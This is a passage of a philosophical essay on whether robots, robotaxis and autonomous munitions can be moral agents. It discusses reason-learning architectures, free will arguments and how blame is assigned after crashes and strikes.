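*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and Jahn, 2024) proposes a newer design, meant to let a machine learn moral reasons. It starts with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and adds a module that works out the agent's obligations from the facts it observes. The module removes any action that the best reasons don't support, and the agent chooses among the rest. A "moral judge" gives feedback on particular cases, which the module uses to improve its reasoning.

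Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested a first version. Her simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may push people off the bridge if it collides with them, and anyone in the water will drown unless the robot rescues them. Its moral reasoning consists of rules such as these:

- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
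- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

The module can also rank the rules for cases in which the robot can't follow both. Suppose a robot that hasn't yet learned the rule about rescue delivers its package while someone drowns. The judge then indicates that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. The module can enforce the ban on pushing by removing a dangerous step, but a rescue takes a series of steps, so a separately trained network takes over and steers the robot to the person. Arkin's governor can block or adjust an attack but can't give the machine a new task in this way.

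In the simulations, the robot learned the reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. Dargasz also compared this approach with a popular method that builds moral value into the rewards. She considers the results promising but reports limitations in the design and the prototype. One advantage is that a learned rule applies wherever the same facts recur, so the robot does not have to relearn about drowning at every bridge.

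These results are encouraging for machines whose moral problems people can describe in advance, but the robot's abilities are still narrow. The judge can teach the robot that people in the water matter because the robot can already represent the fact that someone is in the water. If someone were choking on the shore, the robot could not represent that fact, so it could not attach a rule to it. Also, the judge in the prototype was a rule-based program, so the experiment did not test whether the robot could learn from people who disagree or change their minds.

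The ranking is also crude. Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is arguably reasoning soundly, as long as it ranks rescue higher. Many people would disagree, and most would first want to know whether the robot could save both, which a simple ranking of the two obligations doesn't take into account. Dargasz herself discusses how the framework leaves out consequences and their probabilities.

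*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) presents an architecture with a similar division of labour. One module handles moral reasoning, and another selects actions within the limits set by the first. An outside adviser, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, corrects mistakes by explaining what the agent should have done and why. A delivery robot in a simulator can learn a great deal from such corrections, but a munition may not receive its first one until after it has killed the crew.

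van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, doubt that anyone could give a robot a complete moral framework, partly because values come with exceptions and background assumptions that are hard to encode or teach. They recommend aiming for mistakes that are rare and have minor consequences, much as the designers of a playground accept that children will fall and avoid hard ground. This is a sensible approach to robotaxis, and it doesn't depend on the car being a moral agent.

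### Would a general-purpose model be enough?

A large language model can discuss bleeding cyclists and unusual surrenders, so putting one in a vehicle or drone might seem to solve the problem. *Artificial Persons* (2026) claims that current AI systems can pick out what matters morally in new cases, and that wording affects their judgements less than it affects those of typical people. It adds that these abilities may not yet amount to a capacity for a sense of justice, the first of the philosopher John Rawls's two "moral powers".

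*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current language models already show some responsiveness to reasons. A model has to keep track of its users' reasons to work out what they want, and if it can respond to other people's reasons, it is hard to see why it couldn't respond to its own. But an agent can follow someone's reasons closely without being moved by them, as a con artist does with his victim. *Against Coercion* also holds that weak responsiveness is enough, which requires only that the agent would recognise a sufficient reason and act on it in at least one other situation. The woman who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million could pass that test, so passing it would not show very much about a model.

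A general-purpose model in a car would have to both recognise the injured man's need and stop because of it. *Against Coercion* itself notes that a language model can write a deep analysis while remaining passive in action. Engineers can train such a model to plan a car's path, as Waymo did with EMMA, but this doesn't guarantee that the model's wider knowledge will affect the path. In the models Manalu and colleagues tested, the written reasons sometimes barely affected the path. If a model wrote "this man needs a hospital" and the car kept driving, the model would at best have receptivity without reactivity.

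Researchers could test for both by placing the model in a simulated car that can stop, open its doors and change its destination. They would exclude scenes of injured people from the driving data and then vary the facts.

| What the car meets | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A man bleeding heavily, with nobody near | Stop, call for help and consider taking him to hospital |
| The same man, with paramedics treating him | Leave them room and drive on |
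| The same man, on an obvious film set | Drive on |
| The same man, while the passenger is having a heart attack | Call for help for him without delaying the passenger |
| An uninjured man who wants a lift to a party | Drive on |

A car that stopped in every scene would be reacting to people at the roadside, and one that stopped whenever it detected red liquid would fail on the film set. If the car's behaviour changed in the right way across many such sets of scenes, it would show the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require, and its path would show that it could react. People who had no part in the training should choose the scenes, because the test is meant to find out what the car does when the reason is one its developers did not expect. A similar test for a munition would present many unfamiliar forms of surrender, along with people who behave oddly but are still fighting.

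Some would not accept even a very good result as proof that a system responds to reasons. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies guidance control to AI and asks for much the same evidence, including different responses to different reasons and coherent values across contexts. But it argues that a system trained entirely against a fixed reward signal might fit the description of reasons-responsiveness and still lack the process that makes it genuine. It concedes that no one yet knows whether this difference can be tested. If a model handled hundreds of unforeseen cases well, its training would be a weak reason to dismiss the result, since people's responsiveness also depends on how others raised them. The fixed signal would be a stronger objection if it left the model unable to revise values that someone had shown to be mistaken.

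General capacities would also make a vehicle harder to predict. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the abilities a general-purpose learning robot develops will depend on tasks and settings its designers did not anticipate. If a car can leave its route to help an injured stranger, a thief can divert it by faking an injury. A regulator might reasonably prefer a car with narrower capacities that alerts a human whenever it detects someone lying beside the road.

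## If people are mechanisms too, is moral agency a delusion?

For Selmer Bringsjord, even a car that responded correctly to every injured stranger would not be a moral agent, because it would still be running a program. His example is PERI, the robot that can hold a globe or drop it, where dropping it represents a bad act. He argues that PERI can't freely choose to drop the globe. If its program makes it do so, the programmers determined the outcome, and if a random element does, nobody determined it and PERI had no more control than a tossed coin.

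This argument applies to people as well as computers. When a driver runs a red light, either the state of her brain and surroundings determined that she would, or something in her brain happened by chance. She didn't choose how her brain developed, and chance gives her no control. Sullins therefore replies that people are "no better off than PERI". He says that socialisation is a kind of programming, and that our beliefs, goals and desires are products of culture, education and brain chemistry. He concludes that the strong kind of free will Bringsjord demands is a distraction, since people may not have it either.

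Someone who accepts this comparison could conclude that robots might be moral agents. They could also conclude, as the delusion view does, that nothing, humans included, is a moral agent in the sense that ordinary blame assumes. Before choosing between these conclusions, we should ask whether people are like PERI, since people's rules for living don't come from a programmer.

### Who supplies the rules?

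In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), Hew tries to distinguish people from machines by tracing who or what supplied the rules a system follows, who or what supplied the supplier's rules, and so on. A system can have several suppliers, so there may be several such chains. According to Hew, if every chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for what it does.

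Here is one chain for each of three systems:

- Mousetrap → the people who designed, built and set it
- Robotaxi with a learned driving model → the training program → the engineers who wrote the program
- Adult driver → herself → herself → and so on without end

A machine that learns still depends on rules its programmer wrote. Machine learning changes the rules a system acts on, but the program that makes the changes stays as the programmer wrote it. Hew says the same of evolutionary computing. The software generates many candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the better ones and varies them, but a programmer specifies how it selects and varies them.

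Adding more machines to the chain doesn't remove responsibility either. Suppose someone builds a machine that builds another machine, and so on for a thousand generations, until the last one makes an ordinary mousetrap. A person could have made the same mousetrap by hand, so it seems odd that the long chain should relieve anyone of responsibility for it.

To escape, a system needs at least one chain that never ends with an outside human. Hew thought the most promising way was a loop in which a system rewrites the rules by which it acquires rules, but considered this beyond foreseeable technology. That forecast is more than a decade old, but it still fits Waymo's cars, because people at the company decide what the training rewards and which software to release.

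On Hew's view, an adult can be a moral agent because she helps supply her own rules. But a sceptic would dispute this, and Hew offers little argument for it. Suppose a woman who learned to drive from a reckless father has a near miss and decides to slow down. She has changed one of her rules, but she did so because the near miss frightened her and because she cares about other people. She didn't supply her capacity for fear or, originally, her concern for others. If a fixed training program disqualifies the robotaxi, a fixed capacity to learn from frights might seem to disqualify her too.

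Hew could reply that evolution gave her this capacity, and that only chains ending in outside humans count against a system. The woman would then still be a moral agent and the car would not, but the reason would be that nobody designed her, rather than that she supplies her own rules.

### Ann, Beth and the reward function

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because how they acquired these capacities can matter a great deal.

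They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she reflects on her new life, fully approves of it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their psychology is now the same in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's past.

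Mele's explanation is that a value isn't authentically a person's own if it is compelled, roughly meaning that she can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be in that position. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots that learn. Such a robot needs an initial objective, such as a reward function that scores its behaviour during training, because without one it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. Its makers supply the objective, and the robot can't discard it. For example, NVIDIA's training formula penalises jerky driving, and a model trained with it can't lower the weight NVIDIA gave to smoothness.

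Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uncomfortable with killing, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we could tell the same story about a robot.

They anticipate Sullins's reply that genes and upbringing program people too. They answer that external factors may well determine what people are like, but that the *kind* of determination is what matters. The distinction is sensible, but they undermine it by adding that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. Evolution has given people many attitudes that they didn't choose and can't shed, such as an aversion to pain. The peace activist still has these attitudes, and his discomfort with killing may have grown out of one of them. If these attitudes don't undermine his autonomy,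 it is unclear why one fixed objective should undermine the autonomy of a robot that could reconsider everything else.

The mercenary's story suggests a better explanation of the difference. He can recognise reasons against the way he lives and change his life because of them. However he came to have this ability, he has it now, and current robots don't.

### Could anyone design a moral agent?

Gudmunsen thinks it does matter whether another agent is behind what someone does. He discusses another of Mele's examples, in which Diana knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its exact state. She assembles a human zygote atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring about a certain event thirty years later. Ernie deliberates rationally and does what he judges best. But in an extended version of the story, Diana has planned everything Ernie will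 ever do, and Gudmunsen thinks this leaves him without autonomy.

To explain why, Gudmunsen adapts a theory by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias about the "causal source" of an action, which is roughly the earlier factor on which the action most reliably depends across a range of circumstances. If you decide to go home and do so, the source is normally your decision, because you would have stayed out if you had decided to. If a kidnapper was determined to take you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper. On Gudmunsen's account, you are not autonomous in doing something if its causal source is another agent's action.

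He restricts this to agents because of an example from Hannah Tierney and David Glick. A distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might turn out to be the causal source of the crash, but the driver is still to blame.

Most people pass Gudmunsen's test. Parents influence their children, but an adult's own decisions are usually a more reliable guide to what she does than anything her parents did. Someone raised in a cult might fail the test for many of her actions. A person with a few implanted habits would fail it only for those habits and could still be responsible in general.

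The robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses seem to fail. Waymo's design for priority vehicles and its later update explain their behaviour on many different streets. But Gudmunsen's reason for denying that driverless cars are autonomous in the philosophical sense is simpler. He says they don't select their own goals or rules, but points out that this isn't evidence that being designed disqualifies them.

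He thinks people could design an autonomous agent if they didn't control what it came to value. The most promising method, in his view, is to let artificial agents evolve in a simulated world. Hew would object that a programmer still sets the rules of the simulation. In a later article, *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, although some make such agents harder to design than others.

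Taking the designer out of a machine's history does little by itself to make the machine a moral agent, however. Suppose Waymo held a lottery to set the weight its cars give to a passenger's safety. No engineer would have chosen the weight, but a car that swerved because of it would be no closer to making a decision of its own. Gudmunsen can accept this, because he also requires a moral agent to respond to moral reasons.

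It is harder to explain why a designer's involvement should matter. The philosopher Gary Watson sees no relevant difference between being determined by another agent and being determined by nature. If an ordinary conception had happened to produce a man identical to Ernie, in the same surroundings, he would have made the same choices for the same reasons. Watson concludes that Ernie could be as free as anyone else. But one could also conclude that neither Ernie nor anyone else is free, which leads back to the view that moral agency is a delusion.

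### Strawson's regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson set out the most direct argument for the delusion view in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People do what they do because of how they are, including their characters, values and motives.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for an act, a person must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in the respects that led to the act.
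3. To be ultimately responsible for how she is, she must have chosen to be that way, and she must have made that choice on the basis of some earlier preferences.
4. To be ultimately responsible for that choice, she must also have chosen those earlier preferences, on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

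Suppose a driver hits a cyclist because she was reading a message on her phone. She is impatient and hates leaving messages unanswered. Perhaps she could have worked on her impatience years ago, but whether she tried depended on how much she cared, and that depended on what she was already like. If we keep going back, we reach a small child who had not chosen anything about her character.

Strawson's argument applies even if people aren't mechanisms and determinism is false. If an undetermined event in the driver's brain made her look at the phone, that was bad luck. An immaterial soul wouldn't make her ultimately responsible either, because the soul would have an initial nature it hadn't chosen. So people who fear that neuroscience will expose moral agency as a delusion are worrying about the wrong thing, because if Strawson is right, ultimate responsibility is impossible whatever people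 are made of.

Strawson is discussing a very demanding kind of responsibility, which he illustrates with the idea that it could be just to reward some people with heaven and punish others with eternal torment in hell. One could agree that nobody is responsible in this sense and still ask how much of ordinary morality depends on it.

### What Pereboom would keep

Derk Pereboom, unlike Strawson, thinks a being could conceivably have the free will that blame requires, if it could originate its own decisions without earlier events settling them. But given our best physical theories, he sees no good reason to believe that people can do this. He argues against "basic desert", the idea that someone deserves blame or punishment simply because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not any good will come of it.

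His best-known argument uses four cases in which a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly when he makes the decision |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | His family and community trained him rigorously as a child |
| 4 | He grew up normally in a deterministic universe |

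In every case Plum can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons to some extent, and he never acts on an irresistible urge. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him directly. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next makes Plum responsible. For example, it shouldn't matter whether the neuroscientists intervened a few seconds before the killing or forty years earlier. If Pereboom is right, Plum isn't responsible when he grows up normally either.

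Pereboom would still keep much of moral practice. He can say that killing White was wrong and that Plum has reason to regret it. People can protest, ask Plum to acknowledge what he did, and try to change his character. They can also detain him if he is dangerous. Pereboom compares this to quarantining someone with a serious infection, which can be justified even though the patient deserves no punishment. Neither the patient nor Plum should suffer more than necessary. Pereboom would give up retribution and the kind of anger that assumes a wrongdoer deserves to suffer.

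On this view, nobody has basic desert, so the driver who read the message doesn't deserve to suffer for hitting the cyclist. But she can still take part in moral criticism, unlike a robotaxi that hits a cyclist. Her friends can point out what she risked, and she can see that she did wrong and put her phone away on the next journey. Engineers can prevent a robotaxi from repeating its mistake, but not by giving it a moral reason.

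### Control without self-creation

Compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, reject the second step of Strawson's argument. They point out that in everyday life we excuse people for particular reasons. A driver may be blameless because someone drugged her, threatened her or tampered with her brakes. People don't plead that they didn't create their own characters, since this would excuse careful and reckless drivers alike.

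For compatibilists, responsibility depends on whether the driver controlled what she did and could respond to reasons, as on Fischer and Ravizza's account. If she would have put down the phone on seeing a child in the road, she had some ability to respond to reasons and failed to use it. She can be responsible without having created that ability herself.

Compatibilists disagree about manipulation. Harry Frankfurt thinks people are responsible for actions whose motives they identify with, even if a manipulator gave them those motives. Fischer, as Gudmunsen reports, distinguishes between Pereboom's cases. When neuroscientists manipulate Plum as an adult, the process that produces his decision isn't his own, but when they program him from the beginning, it can be, because the programming doesn't bypass a mind he already has. This distinction also explains what was wrong with brainwashing Beth,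 who lost values she had reached through years of reflection, while leaving open the possibility that a designed agent could be responsible.

The delusion view has some support in everyday life. Many people blame a violent man less when they learn that he had a brutal childhood. Compatibilists can say that the childhood damaged his ability to respond to reasons. But people may also think that they could have turned out the same way, which has some force even if his abilities are intact. He had no say in his starting point, and that seems relevant to whether he should suffer for its own sake.

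The compatibilist reply is therefore convincing for most of what people do when they hold each other responsible, such as demanding explanations, expecting apologies and asking for amends. It is less convincing as a defence of retribution. The modest kind of responsibility that compatibilists defend is enough for a driver to answer for hitting a cyclist, though Strawson could object that they have changed the subject from ultimate responsibility.

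It also means that PERI is disqualified because it can make only two relevant movements and doesn't know that one of them represents something bad, not because it has a program. A robot that understood what it was doing and could change its mind for good reasons would be a much better candidate, even if it too ran a program.

Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, criticises Johnson for grounding moral agency in a special human freedom that escapes determinism, because we would then have to settle the free will debate before we could say anything about machines. Like Sullins, he denies that autonomy in the engineer's sense is enough for responsibility. If a drone flies itself to a location that a person programmed and hits civilians there, a human made the mistake.

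### Would a perfectly logical machine be freer than we are?

Joseph Emile Nadeau reaches the opposite conclusion from Bringsjord. According to Sullins, Nadeau holds that an action is free if and only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it. In Nadeau's view, only an agent that runs on a strictly logical theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises by fixed rules, could do this, which rules out people but not robots.

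The main problem is where the premises come from. Given "never injure anyone just to save time" and "driving on would injure someone just to save time", a theorem prover can derive that the car should not drive on. Given "never be late" and "stopping would make us late", it can derive just as validly that the car should not stop. The validity of a derivation doesn't show that its premises are worth accepting. If the machine has to think out its premises too, it needs further premises to do so, which leads to a regress much like Strawson's. If it can take them as given, somebody else has supplied them, and Bringsjord's objection to PERI applies.

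Strict deduction is also awkward for moral reasoning because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add another premise. But a new fact often gives us a good reason to withdraw a moral conclusion. A taxi driver may reason that she should drive straight to the airport because she promised to, and then see a man bleeding at the roadside. A strict theorem prover would still conclude that she should drive straight to the airport unless its premises already made an exception for such cases, and nobody could list every exception in advance. Logicians have developed systems that can withdraw conclusions, but these don't use strict deduction alone.

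Hakli and Mäkelä take almost the opposite view from Nadeau. They suggest that morality may matter to people partly because people are weak and struggle to do the right thing, so robots might be too consistent to be fully moral. This isn't convincing either, since a driver who is never tempted to read her messages is no less a moral agent. Even if Nadeau were right, today's robotaxis wouldn't be free, because they rank paths by a score or generate them from learned patterns, and neither method proves from fully considered reasons that a path is right.

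### Three standards for moral agency

Much of the disagreement is about how demanding the standard for moral agency should be. The table compares a low, a middle and an ultimate standard.

| Standard | What it requires | Thermostat | Robotaxi | Harpy | Most adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Operating without direct human control and causing good or harm | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Middle | Controlling one's actions, understanding moral reasons of many kinds, and being able to change because of them | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
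| Ultimate | Being responsible for the character one's actions come from | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The low standard is cruder than any serious theory. Mindless morality, for example, also requires adaptability, which excludes machines with fixed rules. But the more we lower the standard to admit machines, the less we learn when something meets it. If a thermostat that lets the pipes freeze is a moral agent, we still need another word for someone who turns off her neighbour's heating out of spite.

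The ultimate standard has the opposite problem. Neither the spiteful neighbour nor the thermostat meets it, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It may still be the right standard for some purposes, such as deciding whether anyone could deserve eternal punishment. But it can't be the standard people use when they blame an adult for running a red light and excuse a toddler for pressing the wrong button.

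The middle standard does draw these distinctions. Its requirements are the ones people check when deciding whether to excuse someone, and an ordinary adult can meet them without having created herself. So moral agency is not a delusion, though ultimate desert may well be. Philosophers can still disagree about details, such as whether moral understanding requires consciousness, but current robotaxis and munitions fail the standard whichever side is right.

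If all humans are mechanisms and some humans are moral agents, then some mechanisms are moral agents, but not necessarily all of them. What a mechanism can do depends on how it is organised. A pocket calculator and a washing machine are both mechanisms, but only the calculator can do long division. A driver's brain is organised so that she can understand why she must not pass a stopped school bus. The comparison between people and machines therefore refutes the claim that no machine could ever be a moral agent, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is one.

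### What a deflationist can still say

A deflationary view defines moral agency by observable organisation or explanatory usefulness, and doesn't require consciousness, understanding or ultimate free will. Its defenders could object that the middle standard is unfair because philosophers listed what the beings they already regarded as moral agents could do, then found that machines couldn't do it. This is partly true, and where exactly to draw the line is partly a matter of choice. But the standard doesn't require an agent to be human. It excludes some humans, such as infants, and would include a machine that met it.

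Sullins offers a different defence. He thinks it is enough for agents to have comparable degrees of free will and intentionality at the level at which they interact. Two drivers at a junction seem comparable in this way, and so may a driver and a robotaxi while they work out who should go first. But if the robotaxi scrapes the driver's car, only the driver can discuss whether it was fair to push in.

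Deflationists can make their best case by borrowing from Pereboom. If nobody deserves to suffer, then dealing with wrongdoing mostly means protecting people and correcting whatever caused the harm. Floridi and Sanders already propose to do this with machines, by modifying them or isolating them from the network. Quarantining a dangerous driver and suspending a dangerous fleet would then be much alike. A deflationist could add that talking to the driver and retraining the car are just two methods of correction.

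This does narrow the gap between people and machines, because it removes retribution, which would have made no sense for a machine. But talking to the driver can do more than change her behaviour, because she can dispute the charge. She might reply that the cyclist had no lights and that nobody could have seen him, and if she is right, her critics should change their minds. Engineers who retrain a car may also discover that they were wrong about the collision, but they would have to find that out from the logs, because the car cannot argue back.

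## Who is blamed, and who should be, when a vehicle or drone does harm?

A car cannot respond to an accusation, so people are blamed for a crash, often whoever was closest to it. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road. The only person to face criminal charges was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The police concluded that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

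The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings, and it kept reclassifying her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut its test crews from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, with contributing factors that included Uber's poor safety procedures, Herzberg's crossing where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

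Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days, and in 2019 prosecutors said they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Vasquez deserved some blame, since watching the road was her job. But people who supervise a machine and rarely have to intervene tend to stop paying attention, and the board criticised Uber for doing too little about this. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame when a system they had limited control over fails.

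### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

Experiments suggest that the public tends to blame the person when a human driver and an automated car both make mistakes. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported one set in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a pedestrian died. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less.

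Awad and colleagues therefore worry that juries will be too lenient about faulty software. One recent verdict supports this worry only in part. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot switched on drove through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while its driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 a jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. The driver got the larger share, as the experiments would suggest, but the company's penalty was not lenient. The jury was dividing fault among those who could be liable for damages, so the car got no share.

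### Blaming a pilot, a drone or an AI

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, tested whether people blame a machine as they would a person who made the same choice. They gave 720 online participants a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the blast would endanger a child. Participants read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the strike or cancelled it. They then said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame the decision-maker deserved, from 0 to 100.

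Many participants would not judge a machine. The researchers searched participants' explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine" and found that 29% denied that the AI was a moral agent, and 51% denied that the drone was one. The results below exclude these people.

| Who decided | Said cancelling was wrong | Said launching was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

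Blame followed the same pattern, though the effect was small. After adjustment for participants' overall view of each decision and each decision-maker, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines got 7.2 points less.

In two further studies, with 549 and 556 participants, people said what the decision-maker should do before learning what happened. Between 80% and 83% supported launching, whether the decision-maker was the pilot, the drone or the AI. This is evidence against the idea that people think a pilot has a stronger duty to launch than a machine does. Malle and colleagues think the pilot gets extra blame for cancelling because people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, so that launching is following orders and cancelling is going against them. When the story gave the pilot full authority to decide, this extra blame fell from over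 20 points to 8.5, though the change narrowly missed statistical significance. In another version, the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only once, and the difference between the pilot and the drone was no longer significant.

The studies do not show whether blaming a machine reduces the blame placed on people. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, addressed this more directly with three experiments on a representative sample of the US public. They varied how autonomous the system was and measured how much people blamed the drone's operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Asking about the operator matters because someone could blame a drone a great deal without blaming its operator any less.

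### What blame can tell us about agency

How people assign blame matters for juries and for companies deciding what to call their products, but it is weak evidence that any machine is a moral agent. Malle and colleagues stated in their story that the drone decided, yet about half of those asked about the drone refused to judge it. Whether real munitions decide anything is in dispute. The other half's answers show that blaming a drone makes sense to many people, but not that a Harop can be blamed, because an operator picks its target.

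An earlier experiment shows that people can easily blame the wrong party. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had a humanoid robot called Robovie judge a game of finding seven objects. Everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, 65% of participants held the robot accountable to some degree, whereas none held a vending machine accountable. The experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight and made it give the wrong count, but 71% of participants believed it was acting entirely on its own.

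### Coeckelbergh on appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that if appearance is good enough for judging people, it should be good enough for judging machines. We never inspect other people's minds before we blame them. Even a court deciding whether a defendant acted freely has to go by how he appears, because it has no access to what he was thinking. On Coeckelbergh's view, a robot that appeared to have free will and moral understanding would have "virtual" moral agency, and people could justifiably hold it "virtually" responsible.

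Coeckelbergh compares social life to the theatre. A good actor convinces the audience that his character is grieving, and nobody asks whether the actor himself feels grief. He argues that virtual blame likewise requires only a virtual response, so a robot would not have to suffer when people punished it, as long as it appeared to. He admits that the case for such punishment is weak, since it might only satisfy a desire for revenge and make society less humane.

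Unlike mindless morality, Coeckelbergh's view doesn't lower the standard for moral agency. A machine would have to appear to meet the traditional, human standard, and he thinks no current robot does. Until one does, he says, we should blame designers and users for bad results, and it is up to them to show that they were not responsible. He therefore agrees with defenders of the tool view about whom to blame for a robotaxi crash today.

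Coeckelbergh's comparison with courts helps him less than it seems. A court that has only a defendant's behaviour to go on can still look for more of it, such as old messages or a history of sleepwalking, and change its mind. Coeckelbergh could say that this just replaces a poor appearance with a better one, and he does accept that some perceptions are more adequate than others. But learning that someone was operating Robovie by remote control gives us a more adequate view of the robot because we then know what was producing its behaviour, which Coeckelbergh wanted to remain agnostic about.

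Manufacturers also control how their machines appear. Coeckelbergh says that the designer's challenge is to create the appearance of moral agency. Suppose a robotaxi company gave its cars a trembling voice that apologised after every collision. If the act were convincing enough, people might direct some of their anger at the car rather than the company, which would have spent little to achieve this.

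### Sparrow's three candidates

Robert Sparrow's paper *Killer Robots* (2007) makes the best-known argument that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Its reason might be that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each.

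- The programmers may have taken reasonable care and warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. They also didn't decide to use it, and it can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
- The commander who sent the weapon did not determine what it would attack. If it really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold her responsible for its choice.
- The machine itself is not a fitting object of punishment. People could frustrate its desires by confining or destroying it, but it would not suffer in a way that mattered morally.

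Sparrow also argues that a robot able to suffer in the right way would defeat the purpose of building it, since armies want robots to avoid putting soldiers at risk. He concludes that using these weapons would be unjust, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone accept responsibility for killing them.

The last step of the argument, which rules out blaming the machine, assumes that the machine is not a moral agent. The support for this assumption is incomplete, because being unable to suffer does not by itself make someone blameless. A murderer who dies before his trial can't be punished, but he is still guilty. Sparrow would do better to say that the aircraft doesn't understand why killing the soldiers was wrong. But he describes it as having beliefs, values and reasons of its own, which makes it harder to deny that it could understand this.

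The first two steps require a machine with a good deal of agency, because its choices must be independent enough to relieve the programmers and the commander of responsibility. The gap therefore arises only if such a machine still has too little agency to be responsible itself. A Harpy has far too little agency to relieve anyone of responsibility. A commander who launches one towards a town with a radar beside the hospital knows what kind of mistake it could make.

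Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, thought machines that learn would create such gaps because their makers could no longer predict their behavior. But responsibility rarely requires a detailed prediction. A man who fires a gun into a crowd with his eyes shut is responsible for hitting someone, even though he couldn't predict whom. Waymo's engineers evidently didn't foresee that an update would send cars past stopped school buses, but they knew an update could make the cars worse, which is why Waymo tests updates before releasing them.

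In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) insists that responsibility must stay with the people who decide when and how to use force. Filler adds that a commander who refuses to use AI that could reasonably be expected to spare civilians may also bear some blame.

### Harm for which nobody is to blame

Suppose engineers have tested a munition thoroughly and its commander has checked that the area is empty, but it still strikes a farmer's lorry because of a rare combination of mud and shadow. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that this need not be a moral problem. If engineers correctly build a bridge to withstand the worst storm in 500 years and a worse storm destroys it, nobody is to blame. They think an army may use autonomous weapons if these pose less risk to non-combatants than an all-human force would and the risk is as low as technology allows.

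This reply is right that a harm without a culprit is not always a responsibility gap. There is a gap only if blame seems due, and for a real accident it may not be. If a robotaxi that is much safer than human drivers kills someone in circumstances that no reasonable test would have revealed, the family should receive compensation and an explanation, but possibly nobody did wrong.

The comparison with bridges fits weapons less well. People who cross a bridge benefit from it, and their own government sets the safety standard, whereas the farmer gets nothing from the munition and his enemies decide what risk to him is acceptable. Simpson and Müller's conditions are also hard to meet. A manufacturer rushing tens of thousands of drones to the front may not get the risk as low as technology allows, and then someone is to blame for the harm.

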